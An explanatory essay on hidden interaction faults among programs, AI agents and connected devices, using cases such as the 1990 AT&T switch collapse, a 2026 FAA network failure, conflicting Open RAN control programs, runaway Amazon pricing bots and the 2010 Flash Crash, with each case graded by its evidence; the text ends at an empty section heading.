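# Hidden faults in networks of interacting AI systems and connected devices

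## How programs that work alone can fail together

An *interaction fault* is a failure that arises from a combination of components, each of which does what its designers intended. It has no broken part, such as a worn bearing or a bad line of code, which is where engineers usually look for the cause of a breakdown. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example in *Engineering a Safer World*. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The software treated these signals as a sign of landing, as instructed, and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their written requirements, but the designers had not accounted for what the two would do together.

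Faults of this kind existed before artificial intelligence (AI). They matter more as programs and devices come to act on each other's output with no person in between. The newest of these programs are *AI agents*, which use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through software tools. AI may make interaction faults more frequent or more severe, or it may only add new examples of them.

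### The main terms

A *latent defect* is an error already present in a running system that does no harm until particular conditions occur. For example, a payroll program with a 365-row table, one row for each day of the year, runs without trouble until 31 December of the next leap year. A careful reader could find that error in the payroll code, but could not have found the problem with the lander's legs by reading the lander's software alone. The two kinds of fault often occur together, because one program can create the unusual conditions that trigger a latent defect in another. Latent defects also accumulate unnoticed. A 2002 conference talk published by USENIX, an association for computing research, made the point that normal operation hides errors in error-handling code.

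A *vulnerability* is a defect that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner forbids. It can be in one component or arise from the interaction of two. Suppose a door lock obeys any command from inside the home network, and a lamp on the same network takes commands from the internet. Each maker might defend its own design, but together the two designs let anyone who controls the lamp unlock the door. The lock and the lamp are both *Internet-of-Things (IoT) devices*, physical objects that sense or act and connect to a network.

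How far a fault spreads depends on how the parts are linked. *Tight coupling* is a link so direct and fast that people cannot step in before a fault passes through it. For example, if a bank settles large transfers within a second instead of holding them overnight, a clerk has no time to notice a mistyped amount. A *cascade* is a failure that spreads because each failed part adds load to the next or sends it bad data. Suppose three servers, each able to handle 50 requests a second, share a load of 120. If one stops, the other two receive 60 each and stop as well.

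In a *feedback loop*, a program's output returns as its input through other programs or the physical world. A garden lamp set to switch on in the dark will flash all night if its own light falls on its sensor. Some loops are much longer and harder to see. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, points out that a model's predictions change later data once people use them.

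A *shared dependency* is a component, supplier or AI model on which several apparently separate systems rely. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives the everyday example of people who register one phone number or email address as the fallback way into many accounts. If they cancel it and forget to update the accounts, they lose the fallback for all of them at once, and may find out only when they urgently need it.

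### Why testing misses combinations

A manufacturer can test its own product thoroughly, but testing it with everything it may interact with is much harder, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. A system of n parts contains n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs, since each part can pair with n − 1 others and adding these up counts every pair twice. If each part is either on or off, the whole system has 2^n possible states, and each additional part doubles that number.

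| Parts | Pairs | Groups of three | On/off states of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | about 1,126,000,000,000,000 |

At one test per second, testing every combination of states for ten on/off devices would take 17 minutes. Fifty devices would take about 36 million years, or 36 years at a million tests per second. Testing every combination becomes unmanageable well before fifty devices, since 34 on/off switches already allow 17 billion settings, according to a tutorial by SBA Research (2019), a security research centre.

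Real devices are also more complicated than switches. A thermostat has dozens of settings, and the order of events can matter. Ten devices can switch on in 3,628,800 different orders. Adding a fifty-first device creates 50 more pairs to test and doubles the number of states. If each of fifty devices received one software update a month, there would be 600 updates a year, and each would require retesting 49 pairs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise concludes that any AI agent in a group needs testing again after an update. The fifty devices may also come from thirty companies and be connected for the first time in one customer's house, so no company ever has the full set to test.

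Connected systems can work despite these numbers because most combinations are harmless. Many parts don't affect each other. A bathroom light, for example, makes no difference to a dishwasher. If fifty devices formed 25 pairs and no pair affected another, a tester could check the four states of each pair, 100 cases in all, and learn as much as by testing the full quadrillion combinations.

Faults that depend on a combination of conditions also tend to involve only a few. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied software failures between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two conditions were enough to cause most failures, progressively fewer failures needed three or more, and all or nearly all involved at most six. NIST gives the example of a fault that appears only when an altitude reading is zero and a volume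 reading is below 2.2. Some test methods rely on this pattern, but it comes from failures that somebody recorded and traced, largely within individual applications. It is less certain to hold where the relevant conditions are spread over several companies' products and nobody can see all the logs. Testers also can't tell in advance which few combinations are harmful.

### Perrow's "normal accidents"

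The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a similar view by studying industrial disasters. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow's later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, traces the meltdown to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the core melted.

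Perrow classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions can be linear, as on an assembly line, where a stoppage in the middle has no unexpected effect near the end, or complex, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that in such systems small failures will eventually combine in a way that no one foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable part of the system, though he expected them to be rare. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this literature to AI, adds that they come as a surprise because designers who had foreseen the failure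 would probably have redesigned the system to prevent it.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that it is overly pessimistic to consider such accidents inevitable. They also note that Perrow concentrated on accidents that begin with something failing. The Mars lander's parts did not fail, so interaction faults and Perrow's normal accidents overlap but are not the same.

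Perrow wrote that ordinary component failures are vastly more frequent than system accidents. He reviewed the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters and decided that none was truly a system accident, because in each case people had made large and avoidable mistakes. He also criticised investigators for blaming accidents on the conditions they find afterwards, when nobody visits the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. The same objection applies to any collection of software failures, which can show that a mechanism exists but provides very little evidence of how often it does harm.

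Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, extended Perrow's framework to AI. Williams and Yampolskiy had made part of this case in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), arguing that a larger role for AI components makes a system harder to understand and so more prone to normal accidents. Bianchi and colleagues begin with complexity, which they illustrate with translation software. Early programs worked in separate steps, and checks at each step could catch an error before it reached the next. A modern system does the whole job in one neural network, which has no such checkpoints, and nobody can predict how it will respond to a new input.

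The three researchers judged that AI models were not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change as developers connected language models to other software, and concluded that a normal accident involving AI would eventually happen. They also added two properties to Perrow's original two. The first is availability, since almost anyone can run an AI model but very few organisations can build a reactor. The second is incompleteness, meaning that a model works only up to some level of accuracy and may do badly on inputs unlike its training data. The essay's main example is a self-driving car that takes spoken instructions through a language model with access to the brakes and steering. Requiring the passenger to confirm each operation on a screen would loosen the coupling.

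The essay argues by analogy and reports no normal accident in an AI system. It also presents Chernobyl as a disaster that unfolded much as Perrow had described, but Perrow himself disagreed, which weakens the argument. The essay's prediction about coupling, made in September 2022, has better support. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had devoted a principle to failures that emerge between AI agents through poor coordination, feedback loops and cascades. This is good evidence that developers now connect models to each other and that researchers worry about it, but it doesn't show that the predicted accident has happened.

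### What AI could add

Four features of AI could plausibly make interaction faults worse. They are hypotheses, and the cases may contradict any of them.

Developers train AI models on examples and do not write out what the model must do for every input. This undermines the usual way of diagnosing an interaction fault, in which an engineer compares the software's behaviour with its requirements, as with the lander, to decide whether it worked correctly. Leveson observes that where no requirements exist, stated or assumed, no behaviour can count as a failure. It may therefore be unclear whether a trained model "worked as designed". Training data can also omit combinations of conditions, just as testing can. Rick Kuhn, one of the NIST researchers, wrote in *Interaction Explosion* (2019) that autonomous systems often fail when they meet a combination that was missing from their training data.

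*Coding agents*, which are AI agents that write, change or deploy software, may also produce more code than people can read. If users approve code they have not read closely, latent defects should accumulate faster, and fewer people will know how the parts fit together. AI could also have the opposite effect, because a model can review code that no human would have had time to check.

Speed is a separate concern because, as Bianchi and colleagues point out, a model that makes errors at the same rate as a person but works faster will make more errors in the same time. At a 1 percent error rate, a clerk who handles 100 cases a day makes one mistake a day, while a program that handles 100,000 makes 1,000. Speed also tightens the coupling between programs. If a program acts within seconds but its supervisor doesn't check the log until evening, other programs may have acted on a mistake all day.

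When many organisations use the same model, it becomes a shared dependency. Suppose two reviewers each miss one flaw in ten. If their misses are independent, only one flaw in a hundred will get past both. If both reviewers are copies of one model, they may miss exactly the same flaws, in which case the second review adds nothing. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) raises the related concern that negative patterns of behaviour spread faster among agents that are very similar. A supplier that changes a widely used model can also change the behaviour of every system built on it at once. The supplier can reduce that risk with a *staged rollout*, releasing the change to a small part of the system first and extending it only if nothing breaks.

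Learned behaviour is the only one of these four that would cause new kinds of faults. The others would cause more of the faults that engineers already know, or faults that spread further.

### Grading the evidence

Claims about hidden interactions range from documented outages to speculation, so each claim in the cases carries one of four *evidence grades*:

- *Observed failure*: something went wrong in a system in ordinary use, and somebody documented it. This is the best evidence that a mechanism operates outside the laboratory, although the cause may still be an inference. Investigators could not examine the wreck of the Mars Polar Lander.
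- *Experiment on real systems*: researchers deliberately produced the fault in actual products or software. An experiment can establish a cause more firmly than an outage report can, but under conditions that the researchers chose.
- *Simulation*: the fault appeared in a model of the system. How much this is worth depends on how closely the model's assumptions match the real thing.
- *Scenario*: someone has reasoned that the fault could happen. The talking self-driving car belongs here.

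A single case can need more than one grade. For example, an outage may be an observed failure, while the claim that it could have spread across a whole country remains a scenario.

The second question to ask about each case is what role AI played. AI may have played none, as in the payroll example. It may have been one component, such as a translation model that passes text to conventional software. Or it may have made the decision, as when an agent chooses which files to delete and deletes them. The answer depends on what happened inside the system, regardless of its owner's business. If an AI company's website goes down because an engineer mistyped a network setting, AI played no role.

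## Interference between programs in telephone and data networks

Telephone companies encountered interaction faults decades before anyone connected AI models to each other. Once computers replaced mechanical exchanges, the companies could sell services such as call waiting, voicemail and call forwarding. Each *feature* was a program that changed how the exchange handled a call. A feature that worked correctly on its own could fail when the customer, or the person at the other end of the line, added a second one. Engineers named this the *feature interaction problem*, and in 1992 researchers began a series of international workshops on it.

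### How one telephone feature defeats another

Suppose a parent wants to stop calls from the family phone to an expensive chat line.

1. The parent adds the chat line's number to the phone's block list. The screening program's specification is to compare each number dialled on that phone with the list and refuse any match.
2. A neighbour sets her own phone to forward to the chat line. The forwarding program's specification is to send every incoming call on to the number she chose.
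3. Someone on the family phone dials the neighbour. The screening program finds no match and lets the call through.
4. The forwarding program sends the call on to the chat line.

The family phone is now connected to the number that the parent blocked. Both programs followed their specifications, because nobody dialled that number. The engineers wrote the rule "refuse calls dialled to this number", but the parent wanted "never connect this phone to that number". The two rules have the same effect only in a network without forwarding.

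Checking the block list again each time a call is forwarded could fix this, but the neighbour's exchange would then have to reveal where she forwards her calls, which she may want to keep private. The two exchanges may also belong to different companies. Neither specification covers whose wishes come first, so somebody has to decide.

Other features conflict more obviously. If a second call reaches a busy line, call waiting should play a tone to the subscriber and "forward when busy" should send the call elsewhere, but the exchange can't do both. A feature can also conflict with a copy of itself. If two people forward their phones to each other, a call to either could circulate forever unless the network limits the number of hops. A company therefore has to check each feature against itself as well as against all the others.

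### The AT&T collapse of 15 January 1990

A screening failure misdirects one call, but in January 1990 a small programming error disabled much of the long-distance network of AT&T, then the largest long-distance telephone company in the United States. The network had 114 large computers, called switches, which routed calls and sent each other short messages about them. In December 1989, AT&T had introduced new software meant to help switches recover faster from faults.

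A switch that detected an internal problem would reset itself, which took a few seconds, and signal its neighbours to send it no calls in the meantime. The old software sent another signal when the switch was ready, but the new software just resumed sending calls. When the first call message arrived, the neighbouring switches updated their records to show that the switch had recovered.

The defect was in the code that handled those messages. The code had a list of cases, one for each type of message, and in one case the programmer had put a "break" instruction inside an if–else test. In the C programming language, a "break" there exits the whole list of cases, so the program skipped the lines that processed the message and located its data. It then continued as if it had located the data, and overwrote information that the switch needed.

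The instruction ran only if a second message from the recovering switch arrived within about a hundredth of a second of the first, while the neighbour was still recording it. The error therefore stayed latent and did no harm for about a month. On the afternoon of 15 January, a switch in New York had a minor fault, reset itself and began sending calls again. Closely spaced pairs of its messages corrupted data in neighbouring switches, whose safety checks detected the corruption and reset them, as designed. When those switches recovered and resumed sending calls, they caused the same corruption and resets in other switches, including some that had only just recovered.

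The resets kept going because each one caused, on average, more than one other. Suppose a recovering switch sends calls to 100 others, each with a 2 percent chance of receiving two messages too close together. On average it will cause two more resets, each of which may cause two more. If the chance is only half a percent, the average falls to one half and the resets die out. AT&T's engineers ended the cascade by reducing the message traffic, which made further resets less likely, until the switches could settle. According to Bruce Sterling's history *The Hacker Crackdown* (1992), the disruption lasted nine hours and about 70 million calls went uncompleted.

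The collapse is an observed failure with a well-understood cause, and AI played no role in it. One component contained a plain mistake that a careful reader of the code could have found, so this was not a pure interaction fault. The interaction between switches turned that mistake into a national outage. The software was a shared dependency, so a backup switch running the same program offered little protection.

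### The US air traffic network failure of 13 November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures across the country because its telecommunications network had become unreliable. The contractor L3Harris, which owns and operates the network, was replacing old copper lines with optical fibre, which also changes how the data travels. Hindustan Times' *How one router flooding the FAA's network forced a nationwide US ground stop* explains that the older method gives each call or data stream its own fixed time slot on a line, while the newer one breaks data into packets that share the line. During the changeover, the network needs devices that translate between the two methods.

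L3Harris was installing such a device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, when the network began receiving some 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. These attempts disrupted radio and radar links at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, according to FAA figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The disruption then spread to several facilities that handle aircraft near airports. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and controllers brought them down safely.

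*Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that 200 to 250 attempts a second would put little strain on modern equipment. But the network also contained Cisco routers made in 2001, which the FAA had been due to replace in 2006. Burke (2026), in *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*, reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told CNBC the newer routers stayed up while the old ones flooded.

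The first symptoms appeared far from the source, when staff at the centre in Indianapolis had trouble talking to flight crews. The agency searched the whole country for the cause and found two possible sources, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had installed a similar device three weeks earlier. The network became stable after L3Harris blocked both sites. This is good evidence that the flood came from them, but it doesn't show how much each contributed, because both went offline. As a precaution, technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

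The FAA reports 12,462 cancellations for that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines, but cautions that the ground stop did not directly cause them all. The flight-tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The totals may differ because the FAA included more small operators. Over three days, the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

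#### Competing explanations

For more than two weeks, officials could not explain why the installation had caused a flood of signals. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary account that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. A technician had tried to install the El Dorado device on 21 October and failed. He returned on 13 November, unaware that the main fibre line had a fault. The fault kept the device from configuring itself properly, but he forced the installation through, which set off the flood over a backup copper line. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, quotes Bedford as saying that nobody had noticed the underlying design flaw until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time". He may have meant the faulty fibre line, the forced configuration and the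 backup copper line.

L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. It has asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change but would not tell Burke which manufacturer it meant. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose Juniper division made the new device, says it has received no such request. Cisco has not commented.

HPE adds that its device is not a router. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, told Burke (2026), in *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked 'As Configured'*, that it is a simple bridge between the old and new kinds of circuit. He said the device had operated as configured, but with multicasting switched on, a feature that sends the same data to many recipients and wasn't needed for this job. His account fits the FAA's decision to disable the broadcasting function elsewhere. It doesn't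 settle who was at fault, because a device can operate as configured even when the configuration is wrong.

Duffy gave senators a simpler explanation on 2 December. He said the device itself was sound, but L3Harris had configured and placed it so that messages circulated repeatedly until they overwhelmed the network. If so, the failure involved a feedback loop much like two phones forwarding calls to each other. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, Duffy also asked his department's inspector general to investigate the contractor and audit the FAA's oversight of it. He complained that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs from the day of the failure, while L3Harris said FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November.

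These accounts are more compatible than they sound. A bad configuration, old routers that could not cope with it and a damaged line could all have been necessary to cause the outage. But everyone offering an explanation has something at stake. L3Harris holds a contract worth up to $3.5 billion, HPE's share price fell after the outage, and Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion and wants a network that L3Harris does not own. The inspector general's findings should carry more weight than their statements.

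The flood and its effects are an observed failure, but the mechanism is still a working hypothesis. If Bedford is right about the fibre line, at least one component was broken, and the case is closer to Perrow's system accidents than to a pure interaction fault. Bedford also told Congress that the episode had revealed "a vulnerability in the system", but nobody has reported an attacker, so "latent defect" is the better term. Officials found no evidence that AI was involved, according to NDTV Profit's *One Router, Over 9,000 Canceled Flights* (2026). The large Microsoft 365 outage that had begun a day earlier was unrelated.

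Officials stressed that L3Harris had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble (Los Angeles Times, *FAA leader faces Congress*, 2026). That record is limited evidence of safety. If one installation in a hundred met the dangerous combination of conditions, there would still be about an even chance of 68 good ones in a row. The earlier sites may also have had working fibre lines, so that they never tested the combination. By Bedford's count, the FAA has about 1,500 copper lines left to convert.

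### AI control programs in mobile networks

The programs in these cases followed rules that engineers had written, but mobile phone networks are beginning to use control programs that learn their own rules. A mobile network divides the country into cells, each served by a radio station. Traditionally, one supplier provided both the radio equipment and its control software. *Open RAN* (open radio access network) is a set of common standards that lets an operator combine parts from several suppliers. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, writes the main specifications.

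Under these standards, operators can add control programs much as phone owners add apps. An *xApp* makes adjustments on a scale from a hundredth of a second to a second, such as moving a user from one cell to another. An *rApp* works over a second or longer, for example to decide which cells to power down at night. Many of these programs use machine learning. According to *PACIFISTA* (2024), a study of conflicts between such programs, several small programs from different suppliers are more practical than one large controller, but nobody could yet guarantee that their decisions would be compatible.

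The O-RAN specifications distinguish three kinds of conflict:

- A *direct conflict* occurs when two programs set the same control to different values. For example, one program assigns a phone to cell A while another assigns it to cell B.
- An *indirect conflict* occurs when two programs change different controls that affect the same thing. Tilting an antenna and changing the rule for switching between cells both move the boundary where phones change cells.
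- An *implicit conflict* occurs when two programs pursue different goals and one harms the other's results in a way that is hard to trace. For example, a program that gives some users the best possible connection may undo the work of another that tries to keep phones from changing cells too often.

A controller can detect a direct conflict by comparing commands. Detecting an indirect conflict requires knowing which controls affect the same part of the network. An implicit conflict may show up only in performance measurements, after the programs have run together.

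#### Energy saving against load balancing

An invented example with two neighbouring cells and 80 users shows how an indirect conflict can develop. The energy-saving program lowers a cell's power when it has fewer than 30 users, which shrinks its coverage and moves 15 of them to the neighbour. When the cell has more than 35 users, the program restores full power and those 15 users return. When one cell has over 40 more users than the other, the load-balancing program changes the rule for which cell a phone connects to, so that each cell ends up with 40 users.

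| Step | Action | Users on cell A | Users on cell B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both cells run at full power | 55 | 25 |
| 1 | Energy saver lowers B's power | 70 | 10 |
| 2 | Load balancer evens out the cells | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | Energy saver restores B's power | 25 | 55 |
| 4 | Energy saver lowers A's power | 10 | 70 |
| 5 | Load balancer evens out the cells | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | Energy saver restores A's power | 55 | 25 |

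Step 6 returns the network to its starting state, so the cycle repeats for as long as the 80 users stay connected. Each cycle moves users between cells 120 times, and every move risks a brief interruption. Neither program would cause this cycle alone. The energy saver would lower B's power once and stop, leaving the users split 70 and 10, and the load balancer would do nothing because the starting gap of 30 would not trigger it.

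The outcome also depends on timing. If the load balancer reacted to a gap of 20 and acted first, both cells would settle at 40 users and stay at full power. The network would be stable but save no energy. A test that ran the programs in that order would miss the cycle.

An engineer could find this conflict by comparing the two programs' written thresholds. A learned program may have no such thresholds. Its choices depend on many measurements at once, and its developers may be unable to list the conditions under which it lowers a cell's power. This suggests that learned behaviour makes interaction faults harder to diagnose, although the cycle can occur without AI.

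#### Measuring the conflicts

*PACIFISTA* describes a system that runs each program separately in a test environment and records statistics on the program's chosen settings and the resulting network performance. The system then maps which programs affect which controls and measurements, and compares the statistics to estimate how severely two programs would conflict. The operator can use this information before deployment to reject a program or remove one from a set. According to *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026), which describes the same system, an evaluation module also runs on the production network and reports how severe a conflict is.

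The team tested pairs of programs on Colosseum, a large radio-network emulator at Northeastern University in Boston. Even programs with similar goals reduced users' data throughput by 16 percent. Programs with opposing goals, such as maximising throughput and minimising energy use, made the network unstable and reduced performance by up to 30 percent. Programs with similar goals may have interfered with each other because each had learned to control a network in which nothing else was changing the settings.

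Colosseum uses real radios and network software, but computers simulate how the signals travel through the air, so the evidence is somewhere between an experiment on real systems and a simulation. It shows that the conflicts can cause substantial losses, but not how often they would occur in an ordinary network, where an operator might notice the slowdown and turn one program off. The statistics may also be misleading if the live network differs from the test environment.

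#### AI agents and the extent of deployment

Newer designs put AI agents in charge of such programs. *AgentRAN* (2025), from a team that includes several *PACIFISTA* researchers, uses language-model agents that take an operator's goals in ordinary language, negotiate with each other and adjust the network's controls. The team demonstrated it on a 5G testbed. Negotiation could resolve some conflicts that fixed programs would leave unresolved, but it also adds a source of error, because two agents may interpret the same instruction differently.

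Operators have started adding agents to working networks. In March 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced RAN Guardian, an agent designed to detect and correct problems in Deutsche Telekom's radio network. The announcement is much stronger evidence of the companies' intentions than of how many cells the agent controls or how often it acts without an engineer's approval.

Adoption figures for Open RAN can also overstate how common competing AI programs are. In December 2023 AT&T set a target of carrying 70 percent of its wireless traffic over open-capable equipment by late 2026. Such equipment makes it easier to combine suppliers, but an operator that installs it can still run control programs from a single supplier, or none that use AI. *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* describes conflict management as critical to the adoption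 of Open RAN, which suggests that networks with many competing AI programs were still mostly a prospect in August 2026. A public outage caused by a conflict between such programs therefore remains hypothetical, although experiments support the existence of these conflicts.

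## Trading and pricing programs

Two pricing programs can push each other's prices in one direction, whereas the energy saver and load balancer in the mobile-network example undid each other's changes and kept returning to where they began. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers' programs raised the price of a biology textbook to $23,698,655.93, which neither seller had intended.

### Two booksellers in a loop

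The book was Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print but available used from $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each listed a new copy for more than a million dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen checked the page repeatedly until he saw the pattern, which he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to be the cheaper of the two. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

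Each round of these two steps multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268429, an increase of about 26.8 percent, so the prices doubled roughly every three rounds. A price that starts at P reaches P × 1.268429^n after n rounds. Growing from $100 to the peak, which is 236,987 times as high, takes ln(236,987) ÷ ln(1.268429), or about 52 rounds. At one round a day, that is seven and a half weeks. The $100 start is an assumption, because the prices had already passed a million dollars when Eisen first saw them. Starting from the prices he first saw, the formula gives the price two rounds later to within $2, and the peak eight rounds after that to within $50.

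Each pricing rule was harmless alone. If bordeebook had kept its price fixed, profnath would have undercut it once and stopped. But even a small mark-up by bordeebook would have made the prices climb. Profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, so the product of the two multipliers exceeds 1 once bordeebook adds more than 0.17 percent. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered it, so it needed a margin.

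On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's then dropped to $134.97. That was still 1.27 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's program was following the same rule as before. A maximum price of $1,000 in either program would have stopped a climb from $100 within ten rounds.

This observed failure was purely an interaction fault and involved no AI. It did almost no harm because a person would look at the price before buying, whereas in financial markets programs also do much of the buying.

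### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes were already down more than 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

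The steep fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Fears about European government debt had unsettled investors. By 2:30 p.m., standing orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against further losses. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) quotes a New York Times article that names the company as Waddell & Reed Financial.

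The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale would take. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that factored in price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours in that sale, compared with 20 minutes in this one.

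The 9 percent rule works if heavy trading means many people want to buy. But trading is also heavy when the same contracts pass quickly between traders who don't want to keep them. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts. They accumulated about 3,300, then started selling. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they traded nearly 140,000 contracts but reduced their holdings by only about 2,000. This trading raised the market's volume, so the company's program sold faster.

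A simplified calculation shows when such a feedback loop can sustain itself. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in the next minute, as buyers resell it. The program then sells 0.09 × m more. If m is above about 11, the program's own sales are enough to make it speed up. The real value of m is unknown because many others were selling too, but contracts were certainly changing hands many times. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 p.m., high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

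By then, standing orders to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter and change orders. More buyers came forward, and the price steadied when trading resumed. The company's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m. while the price rose, so its sales did not drive the market down once there were enough buyers.

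The fall had meanwhile spread to shares, because traders who profit from price gaps between markets had been buying cheap E-minis and selling the equivalent shares. When prices dropped suddenly, many firms' share-trading programs paused, as designed, so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Some orders could be matched only with "stub quotes", placeholder prices that firms post to meet a duty to quote, so some shares sold for as little as a penny and others for as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

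The exchange ended the crisis in the E-mini market by pausing all trades at once. In the stock market, pauses worsened the crisis because only some firms withdrew while other people's orders kept arriving.

#### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of E-mini sales during the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The official figures support the second point, since the seller's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m.

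The 5 percent figure is weak evidence that the company's sale was unimportant, because so many of the other sales were resales by traders passing contracts along. The official report also counts the net sales of "fundamental" sellers, those reducing their position for longer than a few minutes. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. they sold just over 80,000 contracts, while the corresponding buyers took only about 50,000. The company's sales of 35,000 were larger than this gap of about 30,000. This supports the view that its sale mattered, although some of the buyers might have stayed away for other reasons.

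High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined transactions from more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They identified the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. These accounts' trading had the same relationship to price changes during the crash as on the earlier days. Together with slower traders of the same type, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

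This finding fits an interaction fault well, because the fast programs behaved as they did every day and the unusual conditions came from elsewhere. It doesn't rule out that the programs made the fall worse. Kirilenko and colleagues caution that their statistics don't establish cause. The official account drew on an early version of their paper, so the two are not independent.

In 2015 the CFTC accused a trader, Navinder Sarao, of spoofing, or placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Such orders make other traders think many people want to sell. The CFTC (2016) later announced a proposed settlement in which Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini market on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. According to Hedgeweek, the court found that his program's orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all the sell orders waiting in the market. The program changed them over 81,000 times that day,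 and only 81 contracts traded. In a second announcement, the CFTC (2016) concluded that the order imbalance, together with other market events, "directly contributed" to the crash.

The timing of Sarao's orders weakens that conclusion. His program cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, a minute before the steepest fall began. The orders could have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, but they were gone when buyers disappeared. His admission is much better evidence that he manipulated the market than that the crash would not have happened without him.

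Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, present evidence they call suggestive that the link between markets also broke down. Traders who buy in one market and sell in another normally bring in buyers from elsewhere. If they stop, a large seller can sell only to buyers in its own market. The link that carried the fall into shares may therefore have been protecting the E-mini until the link failed.

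These explanations can all be partly true, because they mostly concern either what started the fall or why the market was short of buyers. The crash is an observed failure with a well-documented sequence, but how much each cause contributed is still inferred. The program at the centre of the official account followed a fixed rule and did not use machine learning.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

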